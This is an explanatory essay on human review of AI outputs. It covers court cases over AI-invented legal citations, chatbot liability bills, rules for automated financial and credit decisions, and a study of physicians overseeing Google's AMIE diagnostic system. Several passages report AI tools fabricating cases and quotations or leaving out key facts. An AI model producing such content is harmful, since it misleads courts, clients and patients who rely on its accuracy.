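The English case involved Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man with severe kidney disease and high blood pressure. Haringey, a London council, decided that he was not a priority for housing. He contested that decision and also challenged the council's failure to house him in the meantime. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him and instructed Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister. Her written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. They also said the Housing Act required the council to provide temporary accommodation, but the section she cited only allowed it to.

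Nobody noticed the mistakes for months. According to the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the grounds dated from August 2024, and in October a judge allowed the case to proceed and ordered the council, which had not filed a defence, to house Ayinde. One of the council's lawyers first asked for copies of the cases in February 2025, apparently after a change of staff. The law centre passed the request to Forey, who never supplied them. She drafted a reply that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors", and the law centre's solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, approved it after changing "I" to "we".

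Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. He held that the whole legal team, including the solicitors, was responsible for the accuracy of the grounds. The law centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations. Amadigwe said it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on a case that did not exist.

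A more senior panel then considered whether to punish the lawyers further. In *Ayinde v Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar* (2025), the High Court of Justice held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they or someone else did it. The judges compared this duty with a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work. Forey denied using AI tools, though she later said she might have drawn on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The judges concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about using AI, and that either would be contempt of court. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and might have been poorly supervised. They referred her and Amadigwe to their regulators and cleared the paralegal, who had followed instructions throughout.

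Forey said that nobody had checked any of her written work in the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. The judges asked the regulator to investigate. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because published guidance had not been enough.

The judges heard *Al-Haroun*, a claim for £89.4 million, at the same time. The client had used AI for the legal research, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading it. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument.

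### What a count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court decisions about AI-hallucinated material in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Most involve invented citations, but some involve false quotations or other fabricated material. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. The total covers people representing themselves as well as lawyers, so it does not measure how often professional review fails.

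The count is a minimum because it excludes fake cases that nobody looks up or that a lawyer withdraws before the judge comments. It also does not measure how often AI-assisted documents contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many such documents people have filed. The known cases would amount to about 1% of these documents if there were 200,000, but about one in 9,000 if there were 20 million.

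The database grew from 149 to 690 cases between June and December 2025, or about three a day, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It then grew by about five a day until May 2026, and at almost exactly the same rate until October. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise in 2025, because people would then have found more cases from earlier years too. That argument is weak because lawyers check citations while a case is live, and few have any reason to go back to a brief from 2023. Growing use of AI could also produce more cases even if each document had become more reliable. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of documents filed by people without a lawyer, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared.

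### Errors that leave nothing to look up

A false citation is one of the easiest errors for a reviewer to catch. The draft names the case, so the reviewer can look it up in a free database in a minute or two. The opposing lawyers have every reason to do the same. Charlotin has also built a program that makes this check. UNC Law Library reports that at least one US state has amended its court rules to require people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

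Spotting a real case that does not support the argument takes longer than spotting an invented one, because the reviewer has to read the case. Forey made this kind of mistake about the Housing Act. A check for invented cases would have missed it, but anyone who read the Act would have seen the word "may".

A reviewer cannot find a missing argument or deadline by looking up what the draft says. Suppose a model writes a letter of complaint for a dismissed worker, with every citation correct, but does not mention that she has only two weeks left to bring a claim. The reviewer will notice only if they know the time limit and ask when the employer dismissed her. Her employer has no reason to point out the omission. If she misses the deadline, a court may never learn why, and the case would probably never appear in Charlotin's database.

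Before reading the draft, reviewers should use the client's own documents to work out the deadlines and list the main arguments. Otherwise they will consider only the questions the draft covers. They should also search for authority against the client's position, since a model asked to argue one side may leave it out. Correct citations are weak evidence that the rest of the advice is sound, and they will become weaker evidence as models invent fewer cases. Legal review is expensive because finding an omission can require much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

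### The DoNotPay order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, acted against DoNotPay, which offered a legal chatbot, but did not require a lawyer to review the chatbot's answers. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

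The FTC's final order of January 2025, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer, for instance by applying the law to a subscriber's own situation, unless it has reliable evidence for the claim. The order also covers claims about other professional services, including accounting and medicine.

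The order does not stop the company from offering legal help that no lawyer has read. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked for warnings about inaccurate advice, and another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for independent audits. The FTC (2025) refused both requests because its complaint was about unsupported claims, which the order already prohibited. That position is coherent for an agency enforcing advertising law, but it protects subscribers only from false expectations, and a tenant who never saw the advertisement can still lose a case because of a bad letter.

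### Bills on chatbots and licensed professions

Some legislators want to make chatbot operators liable for the harm their chatbots' advice causes. New York's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would cover law, medicine, nursing, pharmacy, engineering and several other licensed professions. It would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give substantive advice that would be unauthorised practice if a person gave it, according to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026). Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. Warning users that the chatbot is not human would not be a defence, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

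A proprietor is anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology. OpenAI would therefore be responsible for ChatGPT's advice, while a start-up that built a legal chatbot on OpenAI's model would be responsible for that chatbot's advice. The bill covers many professions, and the law firm Dechert contrasts it with narrower laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee.

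*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites no figures but raises a serious problem with the bill. The bill's title refers to impersonating professionals, yet it would cover chatbots that never claim to be professionals. Courts would have to guess where legal information ends and legal practice begins, a line that was already unclear for typists and form-filling software. A company facing lawsuits over it might refuse to answer even simple questions about the law.

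The bill came close to a Senate vote in March 2026, but the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). If it does not pass before the two-year session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would go further by treating chatbots as consumer products. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that a provider could be liable for an injury even after taking all reasonable care. Having a lawyer approve an answer would then make injury less likely but might not protect the provider in court. The bill covers more than professional advice. It went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 19 October 2026 and was still there in mid-November. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills about chatbots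 this year.

Lawyers may also face new statutory duties. A California bill would explicitly regulate their use of generative AI (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). The state would be one of the first to do so.

### People who have no lawyer

The main objection to requiring a lawyer's review is that many people have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without a chatbot, the woman with the credit card debt may realistically ignore the summons and lose automatically. A rule that holds back the chatbot's answer until a lawyer has read it protects her only if she can find and afford a lawyer.

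One reply is that people without lawyers are also the least able to recognise a bad answer. The High Court described a taxpayer, Mrs Harber, who appealed against a penalty without a lawyer and gave the tribunal nine supporting decisions, none genuine. She accepted that AI might have produced them. She had not known that free websites publish real decisions, so in practice she could not make a check that takes a lawyer two minutes. But her case does not show that people without lawyers would do better without AI, because nobody knows how many others AI has helped to win or settle.

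Defenders of licensing also point out that the rules restrict people who supply legal advice, not people who seek it, so Mrs Harber could lawfully use any tool she liked. This argument is weaker for the New York bill, because an operator that feared liability could stop its chatbot from answering, and users would lose the help.

A better response is to let people other than lawyers do the reviewing. Alaska allows trained non-lawyers, supervised by its main legal aid organisation, to help people with some civil problems. They could check a chatbot's letters about debts or benefits for much less than a lawyer would charge. They would still need time, which is scarce in legal aid. Haringey Law Centre had a solicitor, a paralegal and public funding for the case, but still did not look up five citations.

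Regulators could instead test the service and let it answer routine questions without individual review, while sending the most dangerous ones to a person. England's solicitors' regulator has authorised a law firm built around AI, Garfield.Law. This approach is easiest to justify when people would otherwise do nothing, such as leaving a debt claim unanswered. The case is much weaker when bad advice could make someone lose a right they would otherwise have kept. An asylum seeker who drops a valid appeal on a chatbot's advice may be worse off than one who never asked it, and may not get another chance to appeal.

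## Rules for financial advice and credit decisions

Financial regulators have long supervised services without requiring a person to read each answer, and some reformers now propose the same arrangement for legal chatbots. In the United States, software can lawfully recommend investments or refuse a loan before anyone has looked at the case. Tax is closer to medicine and law, because someone must sign a return. European law restricts fully automated credit refusals, but it relies heavily on a right to reach a person afterwards.

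### Automated investment advice

A new client of an automated investment adviser, often called a robo-adviser, answers questions about their age, income, savings, goals and willingness to accept losses. The software turns the answers into a risk level, matches that level to one of a small set of portfolios and buys the funds. It then checks the account regularly and trades if the mix has drifted, for example if shares have grown from 60% to 66% of the portfolio. The client receives individual advice about specific products but may never speak to a person.

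The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates the firm that gives the advice. The firm must normally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and it has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest and disclose its conflicts of interest. The duty is the same whether an employee or a program chooses the funds. In February 2017 the SEC's staff issued guidance for robo-advisers that focused on system design. The staff advised firms to consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information and how the software handles contradictory answers, such as a client wanting the highest growth and no losses. They also suggested that firms test their code before using it and monitor its performance afterwards.

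Small investment advisers usually register with a state, but the SEC lets those that work only online register with it instead. Since March 2025, an adviser relying on this exemption has had to advise all its clients exclusively through an interactive website, where software generates the advice. A firm would put its registration at risk if an employee composed personal recommendations for clients.

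Testing is a reasonable substitute for individual review because a conventional robo-adviser has a limited number of possible outputs. A questionnaire with eight questions and five answers to each has 390,625 combinations. A firm can run all of them overnight and look for any that put a cautious retiree into a portfolio of shares. A human reviewer reading recommendations one at a time would be slower and less consistent. Testing cannot reveal facts about the client that the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as an expensive credit card debt to pay off first.

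Testing can also fail on a large scale. In 2023 the robo-adviser Betterment agreed to pay $9 million after the SEC found that it had misdescribed a service that sells losing investments to reduce clients' tax. Betterment had checked some accounts less often than it told clients, and coding errors had stopped the service from working properly for others. The SEC estimated that clients lost about $4 million in tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts. Reviewing individual recommendations would probably not have exposed the problem, because the software had failed to make trades it should have made.

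Regulators have mostly applied these existing duties to generative AI. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their predictive technology, including AI, but withdrew it in June 2025. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules, including those on approving communications, apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. European Union rules leave an investment firm fully responsible for the suitability of automated advice, and the EU's securities regulator repeated in 2024 that management remains responsible when a firm uses AI. None of these positions creates a general duty to have a person read each recommendation.

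The older approach is harder to justify for a language model that composes its own advice, because nobody can list its possible answers in advance and a firm can test only a sample. The firm could let a tested program choose the portfolio and use the language model only to explain the choice. If the language model makes the choice, reading each recommendation may be the firm's most convincing way to show that it met its duty to the client. Anthropic requires that review when Claude recommends specific investments to an individual, although securities law does not.

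### Tax returns and the person who signs

An American taxpayer signs their return under penalty of perjury, even if a program calculated every figure. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court rejected a taxpayer's attempt to avoid a penalty by blaming tax software. Anyone paid to prepare the return must normally sign it too and include an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service. Federal law does not require most preparers to pass an exam or hold a professional licence, although a few states set their own requirements.

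A paid tax preparer is liable for certain errors that an AI system introduces. For example, a model might claim a home-office deduction for a salaried employee, though most employees have been unable to take one on a federal return since 2018. A preparer who should have known this and signs the return anyway can owe $1,000 or half the fee for it, whichever is greater. The minimum penalty rises to $5,000 for wilful or reckless conduct. A preparer may generally rely in good faith on what the client says, but must ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete.

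The IRS applied its professional rules, Circular 230, to AI in an alert on 24 June 2026. The rules cover lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the agency. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, the alert left the existing duties of diligence, competence and confidentiality unchanged and described technology as "not a substitute for professional judgment". Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* reports that practitioners remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their work and must charge reasonable fees. An accountant who uses AI to finish a ten-hour job in one hour would struggle to justify billing for ten hours.

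Circular 230 lets practitioners rely on another person's work if they took reasonable care in choosing, training and supervising that person. Treating a model like a trusted assistant under this provision would be risky, because an update can make what the practitioner has learned about its work out of date, so it is safer to check the figures against the client's documents.

The rules are weaker for people who only prepare returns. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes preparing returns from practising before the agency, and Circular 230 generally does not cover a preparer without a professional credential. That preparer still has to sign the return and can face penalties. A taxpayer who uses only a chatbot has no preparer, so the only person who must approve the return is the taxpayer, who often could not spot the home-office mistake.

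TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reports that IRS employees may not enter sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools and should not use them to make binding determinations.

### American credit refusals

US lenders must explain why they refuse credit, but federal law does not generally require a person to make the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, usually give a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score is too vague, but "length of employment" or "delinquent past credit obligations" can be specific enough if it accurately describes why the lender refused.

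Regulation B expressly allows credit scoring. It sets statistical standards that a scoring system must meet to count as sound, including the use of data on past applicants and periodic revalidation. When a lender refuses an applicant, the reasons it gives must come from the factors that the system actually scored or, if an employee judged the application, from the factors that the employee actually considered. A lender therefore cannot use a complicated model and then choose a plausible reason from a standard list.

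Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The agency must usually investigate within 30 days. But the lender does not have to reopen the application if the report is corrected. The applicant may have to apply again, and by then the house or van they wanted may have gone to someone else.

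Reasons help an applicant who can recognise a mistake in them, but they are less useful when every fact is correct and the model has weighed them badly. A freelance designer refused credit for "irregular income" cannot tell from that phrase whether anyone considered her three years of signed contracts. Requiring reasons costs lenders less than requiring human review, but it does not give her a person she could persuade to change the decision.

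### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so a lender can violate Article 22 even if the applicant never complains.

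Three exceptions allow a solely automated decision when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

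European data protection authorities have said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human's involvement is only token. To take the decision outside Article 22, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant data. A clerk who automatically refuses every application the system flags does not meet that standard.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, addressed a way around the rule. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman, OQ, she asked SCHUFA for her data. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

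The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Having a bank employee deliver the refusal would therefore have removed much of Article 22's protection.

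The judgment still allows credit scores, but the agency must fit within one of the exceptions. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a national law on scoring provided one. An agency with no contract with the applicant has a weaker claim to the contract exception than a bank does. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the judgment to apply. It clearly covers a bank that refuses 99% of low-scoring applicants, but it might not cover one that refuses 70% after reading their files.

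The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi found that a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a new text.

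### A broader right for borrowers

Article 22 creates a perverse incentive, because a bank that adds a real reviewer before each refusal can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses the right to demand human intervention afterwards. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) reduces this problem for consumer loans. Member states have had to apply their national versions since 20 November 2026.

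Under the directive, a borrower can request human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee made the final decision. The borrower can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision, but the lender does not have to grant the loan. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive also bars lenders from using social networks as an external source of information about an applicant.

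The directive does not cover mortgages, which have their own EU law. Someone refused a mortgage may therefore have to rely on Article 22 for human intervention, even though that refusal is likely to matter more to them than being refused a loan for furniture.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies most AI systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for those used to detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names.

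None of this requires a person to approve each output. Suppose a bank's system decides 3,000 loan applications a day. Two trained employees might watch the refusal rate, look into unusual cases, and be able to reverse any decision or shut the system down. This could satisfy Article 14 even if they open only 50 files, although the number they need to open depends on the system's risks and how it is used. The bank would still have to justify its automated refusals under Article 22 of the GDPR.

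The drafters did require approval of individual outputs in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features. The user may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. Because the drafters spelled out this check for biometric identification, it is difficult to argue that Article 14 implies the same check for every credit decision.

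Article 14 does not yet apply to credit systems. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A system on the market before the new date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the same rule applies to new copies of that model. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged 2026 scoring system without having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

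### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed lenders to automate significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so applicants keep these rights even if a person nominally reviewed the decision.

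Colorado will give people a similar right from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions on lending, insurance, jobs, housing and other important services if an automated system "materially influences" the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. A lender must give notice that it uses such a system and explain the system's role within 30 days of a refusal. An offer can also count as an adverse outcome if its terms are so much worse than those for similar applicants that they effectively shut the person out.

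After an adverse outcome, the applicant can ask for human review. Colorado defines this review more carefully than Anthropic defines its own "meaningful" review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, and understand the main factors behind the output. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for a loan would include payslips or bank statements as well as the score, and must not "default to the system output". The same definition would suit review before a decision, but Colorado requires review only afterwards and on request.

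Even then, the lender must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a lender expects to earn $40 on a small loan and a proper review costs $60, it may argue that no review is reasonable. People who borrow small sums often have the least money, so a broad reading of this phrase would exclude many of the applicants who most need help. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by 1 January and could narrow the phrase.

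Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so applicants cannot sue under it themselves. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, the act drops conditional exemptions that the earlier law gave some federally regulated entities. A refusal notice sent under federal law also satisfies Colorado's notice rules if it contains everything the state requires, so lenders can avoid sending two letters.

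### One refused loan under each rule

Suppose Marta, a self-employed electrician, applies online to borrow 9,000 dollars or euros for a van. The bank uses Claude to read her bank statements and credit report. Claude proposes refusing the loan because her income is irregular and her credit report shows a missed loan payment. The missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name.

If an American bank's software sends the refusal at once, federal credit law does not require a person to review the case first. The bank must give Marta its main reasons and name the credit agency. She can then see that the missed payment is not hers and have the agency correct it, but she cannot make the bank reconsider. In Colorado from January, she could also ask for a review by a person with the power to reverse the refusal, if a review is commercially reasonable. That person would have to look at her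 bank statements and could not simply repeat Claude's conclusion.

A bank in the EU could send the same automatic refusal only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. It would probably argue that automation was necessary to enter into a loan contract, which is not obvious if rival banks use loan officers. If the exception applied, nobody would have to check the decision before the bank sent it, but Marta could then demand a review by someone able to change it. The consumer credit directive would also give her a right to an explanation and a review. From December 2027 the AI Act could also require the bank to assign trained people who can override the system, but they might never look at her application.

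If the bank relied heavily on a credit agency's score instead of Claude's analysis, the SCHUFA judgment would apply to the agency too. Marta could ask the agency how it used the missed payment, and the agency would need its own legal basis for scoring her automatically.

Anthropic's policy would stop the Sunday evening refusal in all of these places, because a loan officer with the power to approve the loan would have to review Claude's proposal first. The policy exempts fixed rules, but if a European bank automatically refused everyone with a missed payment, the GDPR would still treat those refusals as automated, because Article 22 has no exemption for simple formulas.

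The loan officer who reviews Claude's proposal on Monday might notice that electricians are often paid irregularly and that Marta's yearly income is ample. But the credit report shows a missed payment under her name, and nothing in the file suggests a mistake. Unless the officer contacts her, even a careful review could end in a refusal. Marta can correct the error only once she knows about it, so she needs the right to a second review even if the first reviewer did everything Anthropic requires.

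## How a review step works, from draft to release

The review of Marta's loan failed when the bank gathered the facts, before the loan officer opened her file. A full review step has seven stages: gather the facts, draft, hold the draft, show the reviewer the evidence, edit or reject, release, and record.

Vedadi and colleagues used this sequence with guardrailed AMIE, the version of Google's diagnostic AI that interviews patients but leaves individual advice to a physician. Actors played the patients, including Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain. Her case shows how the stages work and where they can fail.

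### Gathering the facts

AMIE interviews the patient by text. It first asks about the main complaint, medical history, medicines and family history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help to choose between them. It then summarises what it has learned and invites the patient to correct or add to the summary.

Amy used that invitation to mention that her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. AMIE had not asked about this. If she had not mentioned it, the physician would have received a well-organised note that left out the most urgent fact in the case, with no sign that anything was missing.

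A text interview also leaves out what a doctor would see and hear, and a reviewer cannot recover that information from the text. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot, again with actors, in which an automated rater scored AMIE and physicians on perception and examination. AMIE scored 42.5% by text and 70.4% with video and sound, while physicians scored 26.2% and 55.0%.

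### Drafting

After the interview, AMIE writes a note in a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports, measurements and test results, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. It writes the two factual parts first and uses them to produce the assessment and plan. If the interview produced nothing for a heading, the software enters "N/A" so the physician can see the gap. Finally, AMIE turns the note into a plain-language message to the patient.

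This order makes the reasoning easier to follow, but an early mistake can affect everything after it. In one case, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then gave its absence as a reason to think gallbladder inflammation less likely. The reasoning was logical, so a physician who read only the assessment would have found nothing wrong. Clinicians who wrote notes in the same study made similar mistakes. Vedadi and colleagues reported rates of invented or misremembered details of 12.5% for AMIE, 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for physicians.

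### Holding the draft

A hold means the software cannot send the draft until a reviewer approves it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that any health service buying such a system check whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect without human review. That is a useful minimum, but an override on request protects people less than an automatic hold, because a patient who doesn't know that software made the diagnosis has no reason to ask for a review.

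Advice is harder to hold for review in a conversation, because the model can give it in the chat while the formal message waits for approval. AMIE therefore has a second AI agent that screens each reply before the patient sees it. If the agent finds advice specific to the patient, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. When Amy, a patient, asked whether she might have cancer, AMIE told her that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

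The screening agent needs a definition of advice, and people disagree about how to apply one. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations and agreed about 80% of the time. In one doubtful case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed blood pressure log would be helpful, which could be a recommendation or a request for information.

A strict hold can also be dangerous. Someone who may be bleeding internally should not have to wait for a physician to reach their case. Clinicians can reduce this risk by pre-approving a fixed emergency instruction that the software shows immediately when a patient reports certain symptoms.

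### Showing the evidence, then editing or rejecting

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the reviewers' screen. They all wanted to see the original conversation as well as the four-part note, which matched their training. The final version shows the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. The reviewer can edit the note and the message but not the conversation. In Amy's case, a physician can find her remark about coffee grounds and check whether the plan treats it as urgent.

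The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the field. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes radiologists checking an AI's finding against the scan, earlier scans, the patient's circumstances and the system's known weaknesses. A loan reviewer would check the AI's decision against bank statements and the credit report.

AMIE's reviewer can either send the message, with or without edits, or ask for a follow-up consultation. Reviewers interviewed afterwards wanted more choices, such as phoning the patient, scheduling tests or calling an ambulance. With only two options, a physician who needs one more fact must either send advice without it or arrange a whole consultation.

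Editing can also leave gaps. Amy's reviewer added safety advice to her message but did not name a drug to reduce stomach acid or specify a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The reviewed plans from both groups of human clinicians included these details for the same case. The reviewer would have had to think of something the draft did not mention, as with a deadline left out of a legal letter.

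### Release and record

Mistakes can still happen after a good review. A physician might correct a dose in the note but forget to correct it in the message the patient reads. The patient's condition may also change while the draft waits. Software can reduce these risks by showing the reviewer the exact text that will go out and by requiring another check if the patient has written again.

A useful record includes the original draft, the approved version, the reviewer's name, the time and the evidence the reviewer had. It should also identify the model version, so that a clinic can tell whether errors increased after an update. A clinic needs both the draft and the final message to find out whether edits helped. Vedadi and colleagues kept both the edited and unedited notes, which let independent physicians judge the effect of the edits.

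### The trial with 60 simulated cases

The team chose the conditions, and a laboratory for simulated clinical exams wrote 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Under British guidance, physician assistants are expected to handle the conditions in half of the scenarios independently, but not those in the other half. An actor played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked under AMIE's rules, so they took a history by text, gave no individual advice, and wrote a note and a message for someone else to approve.

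The 20 overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and had supervised staff before. They did not know whether AMIE or a person had conducted each interview. The team asked them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 physicians then rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the final decisions.

| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
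|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Share of listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overseer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, but the comparison was unfair to the clinicians. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses as they take a history, and the team didn't specially train them to avoid this. The results are better evidence that software can follow this unusual procedure than that it can replace a nurse practitioner.

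The measured rate of withholding advice depends on how raters treat doubtful remarks. Raters found that AMIE definitely gave individual advice in none of its conversations, compared with 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% for the physicians. However, only one rater judged each conversation.

The acceptance rate measures how often a physician was willing to send a message, not how often AMIE's draft was good enough to send unchanged. The overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit AMIE's plan in half the cases, and they often added tests or more urgent care.

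Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study in which physicians had to type to their patients. Typing is probably slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes, probably because they were wordier.

### Why the edits helped so little

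Review exists largely to catch errors, but the overseers' edits lowered the quality of AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved it. The edits improved quality in 4 of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43.

This is partly because AMIE's diagnoses were usually good already, and changing a correct diagnosis can only make it worse. The edits helped the human clinicians' diagnoses more, since these were less accurate to begin with and had more room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this pattern could partly be regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more average ones.

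Overseers also made many edits unrelated to the diagnosis. They shortened the notes, removed AMIE's justifications, and adapted the text for patients, other clinicians or billing staff. They corrected invented details and added safety warnings, which could protect a patient without improving the diagnostic score. In the management plans, edits improved the advice on follow-up but generally made the choice of tests worse.

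But the diagnostic score cannot be the whole explanation, because the independent raters judged that the overseers had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases. The overseers had no training in the task and did not know what kind of clinic they were supposed to be working in, so they could not tell which tests would be available. Some of the disagreement may also reflect ordinary differences between doctors. The team expects that better training and a familiar setting might produce better edits, but this study did not test that.

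The results do not show that AMIE could safely send its messages without review. An error that occurs once in every 100 cases would more likely than not be absent from a sample of 60, and the patients were played by actors, so no one could be harmed. The team also did not plant known errors, so the study cannot measure how often reviewers catch them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employed everyone who wrote the paper.

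### Real patients in Boston

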